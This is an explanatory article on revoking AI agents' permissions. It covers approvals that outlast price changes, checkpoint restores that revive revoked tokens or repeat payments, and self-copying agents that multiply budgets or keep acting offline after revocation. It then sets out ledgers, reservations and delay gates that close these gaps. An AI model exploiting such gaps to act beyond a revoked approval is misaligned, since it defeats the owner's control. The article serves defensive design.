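All five conditions have to hold for the same approval. Suppose the homeowner approves a room at $200, the price rises to $260, and the homeowner approves the new price but then withdraws that second approval. The first approval is still active, but it depended on the old price. A server that checks separately for any active approval and any approval with the current price will find one of each, and book a $260 room that the homeowner no longer approves.

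Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about mistakes like these in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. The vendors have since fixed all of the mistakes. In 12 of the advisories, the product did something the approval didn't cover. In the other five, the approval remained in force after a change that should have ended it, such as someone rewriting an approved script.

Checking permission and making the change in one step is difficult when they happen at different companies, because the homeowner could withdraw the approval just after the hotel checks it. The paper's solution is a reservation that the approval service issues for one exact action. The hotel uses up the reservation as it makes the booking. A reservation can outlast a revocation, but if it is valid for τ seconds and every clock is within ε seconds of the correct time, the hotel can use it for at most

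τ + 2ε

seconds after the approval service issues it. With a ten-second reservation and clocks within half a second of the correct time, the limit is 11 seconds. Much shorter reservations may be practical. In a test between two cloud machines, about 97% of requests finished within a reservation of 100 milliseconds, and nearly all finished within 300 milliseconds. Those requests didn't compete for the same item.

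### Permissions that return with a backup

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints, which are copies of an agent's state that it can resume from after a failure. A checkpoint from 13:00 may contain the travel agent's token and a note that the homeowner has approved the trip. If someone restores it at 15:00, the agent has both again, even though the homeowner revoked permission at 14:00. A server that checks with the issuer will refuse the token, but if the agent's software relies on the saved note, it may still treat the trip as approved.

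*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems that save and restore agents and found no general mechanism for rechecking outside facts after a restore. It gives the example of an agent that saves a list of employees who may receive sensitive documents. If an employee leaves and someone then restores the old list, the agent may send documents to the former employee.

A restored agent may also have an approval it has already used. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ACRFence* with approvals meant for a single use. A server that checked only the signature accepted the approval again in both attempts. A server that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every attempt, because restoring the agent didn't change the server's list.

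That list is also vulnerable if someone restores the server from a backup. Zheng and colleagues cite a report about HashiCorp Vault, a system for storing secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after an administrator restored Vault's database from a snapshot. The report's title calls the token "irrevocable". An authorization server restored from a 13:00 backup could likewise lose its record of a 14:00 revocation, unless it stores revocations somewhere the restore doesn't overwrite.

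Restoring an agent to an earlier state doesn't undo what it did in other systems. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, an agent restored to a point just before a payment made the payment again in all ten trials. Ten trials without a restore produced no duplicates. Banks can usually spot a repeated payment by its reference number, but the model generated a new one each time. Wu and colleagues describe a related problem, where an agent creates a credential and fails before recording it. After a restore, the agent creates a second credential. The first stays active, and nobody knows to revoke it.

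Few researchers have studied recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works included any way to roll an agent back. It recommends that recovery, like delegation, never add to an agent's permissions. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that follows this rule when it starts a copy of an agent from a checkpoint. The system compares the saved permissions with the current ones, removes any that have expired or been revoked, and gives the copy new, narrower permissions. It also discards any pending model actions.

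An old approval can remain in force even if nobody restores anything. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examined how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, stores a permanent approval for a command. Codex saved the beginning of the command, but not the task or the reason for the approval, in a file that applied to every project. In a later session on another project, Codex could run a command with the same beginning without asking. To withdraw the approval, the user has to remember that the rule exists and delete it.

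### Agents that copy or replace themselves

Some experimental agents rewrite their own code, run several modified copies and return to earlier versions. If each copy inherits the original's permissions, a travel agent with $800 to spend could make two copies that spend $1,600 between them. A copy that was offline when the homeowner revoked the original's permission might keep working, and restoring yesterday's version of an agent might also restore the budget it had then.

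Zhu and Wang address these problems in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*. They treat every new version as a separate generation with its own number and a record of all its ancestors. A ledger that the agent can't change stores these records and applies several rules.

When an agent makes copies, they divide its remaining permissions and the original stops. For a budget, the rule is

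*C* + Σ *R*<sub>*g*</sub> ≤ *B*

where *B* is the original budget, *C* is everything that all generations have spent so far, and *R*<sub>*g*</sub> is what active generation *g* has left. If the travel agent has spent $500 of its $800, two copies can share at most $300. When a new version replaces an old one, the ledger stops the old version and starts the new one in a single step, so they can never both be active.

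Revoking one generation also blocks all its descendants. When a copy that was offline at the time next tries to act, the ledger checks its ancestors, so the copy doesn't need to have received a message. The copy needs a new grant from an independent source to continue. Returning to an earlier version creates a new generation with a new number, even if the code is identical, so it doesn't regain old permissions or money already spent. Someone outside an agent's control has to approve its successor.

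Zhu and Wang tested these rules on 32 cases, 14 that the system should allow and 18 that it should refuse. They compared the results with simplified versions of other approaches:

| Rule | Correct decisions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trust an agent as long as its session lasts | 14 of 32 | Allowed every violation |
| Require exactly the same code | 18 of 32 | Refused every harmless change |
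| Revoke permissions along the delegation chain | 23 of 32 | Missed problems such as copied permissions and rollbacks |
| Check each new version separately | 29 of 32 | Missed a shared budget and two problems with ancestors |
| Use the shared ledger | 32 of 32 | None in these cases |

The researchers wrote the cases to show differences their system was designed to handle, so a perfect score is not surprising. They also labeled each code change as safe or unsafe in advance, whereas in practice someone would have to make that judgment. The ledger worked with one modified agent from each of two public projects, but the researchers did not run either project's full self-improvement process. The prototype doesn't verify who is making a request and, like PORTICO, controls only actions that pass through it.

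### What the agent has already read

Revoking access to the calendar stops the travel agent from reading it again. The appointments it has already read may still be in its context (the text the model is working from), its notes, its messages to the hotel sub-agent and the itinerary it has drafted. Similarly, when PORTICO removes access to a file, what the agent has already read stays in its conversation. Zhu and Wang state that their certificate does not prove that such information has been erased.

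Checkpoints can add more copies. According to Wu and colleagues, the agent framework LangGraph can save the conversation after every step and sets no default limit on how many records it keeps. E2B, a service, keeps snapshots of an agent's files and memory until someone deletes them. A passport number that the agent read once could therefore be in dozens of saved states, and deleting the agent's current conversation wouldn't remove those copies.

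A house guest also leaves with information. After the homeowner deletes the guest's key, the guest still knows where the family keeps its valuables and when it is usually away. The homeowner can change a door code the guest has seen, but not the layout of the house. Similarly, a user can replace a password that an agent has read and, with more effort, a passport, but has no such remedy for a medical appointment it has seen.

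A guest forgets details, while an agent's notes can be exact and easy to copy. But the company running the agent can delete its notes, which nobody can do to a guest's memory. Deletion works only if the company can find every copy and the agent hasn't already sent the information elsewhere.

Someone with temporary access can also use it to gain further access. In *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance*, Nino, Minning and Guan (2026) found that a person with brief physical access to a home using Matter, a smart-home standard, could gain access to its devices that lasted after they left.

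### Leaving less to undo

One partial remedy is to delay an action until there has been time to stop it. Khan built SoundGate, which holds each action outside the agent's framework while a person decides whether to allow it. It drops rejected actions and blocks duplicates and anything that arrives after a cancellation. It stopped every failure Khan measured in the six frameworks and added only about a millisecond to each change. Like the other gateways, it works only if every action goes through it.

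The wait for a decision usually matters more than that millisecond. If the gate holds a payment by the travel agent for 15 minutes and the homeowner notices a problem after 10, the homeowner can still stop it. But the fare may rise in the meantime, and holding every small action would bring back the problem of approvals that nobody reads. Delays therefore make more sense for payments and messages than for searches.

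Another approach is to choose reversible actions. The travel agent could book a refundable room, or save an email as a draft instead of sending it. But a reversal is a new action that needs its own permission. Once the homeowner has revoked the travel agent's access, the agent can't cancel the room it booked. The homeowner has to cancel it, or give an agent a new permission that covers only cancellations. Whoever cancels also needs to know what to cancel, which the receipts in Zhu and Wang's procedure would list. Even with a refund, the traveler may be left without a seat on a flight that has since filled up.

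Neither approach does much to protect information that someone has already read, so the best protection is to share less at the start. The travel agent doesn't need a passport number to compare hotels, and the homeowner may be able to give it to the hotel at check-in. If the hotel needs it earlier, a gateway could send it directly without showing it to the model, much as Stripe's payment tokens let a seller charge a card without seeing its number. The model couldn't check whether the passport had expired, so the gateway would have to. The hotel would still have the number, but it wouldn't be in the agent's conversation, notes or checkpoints.
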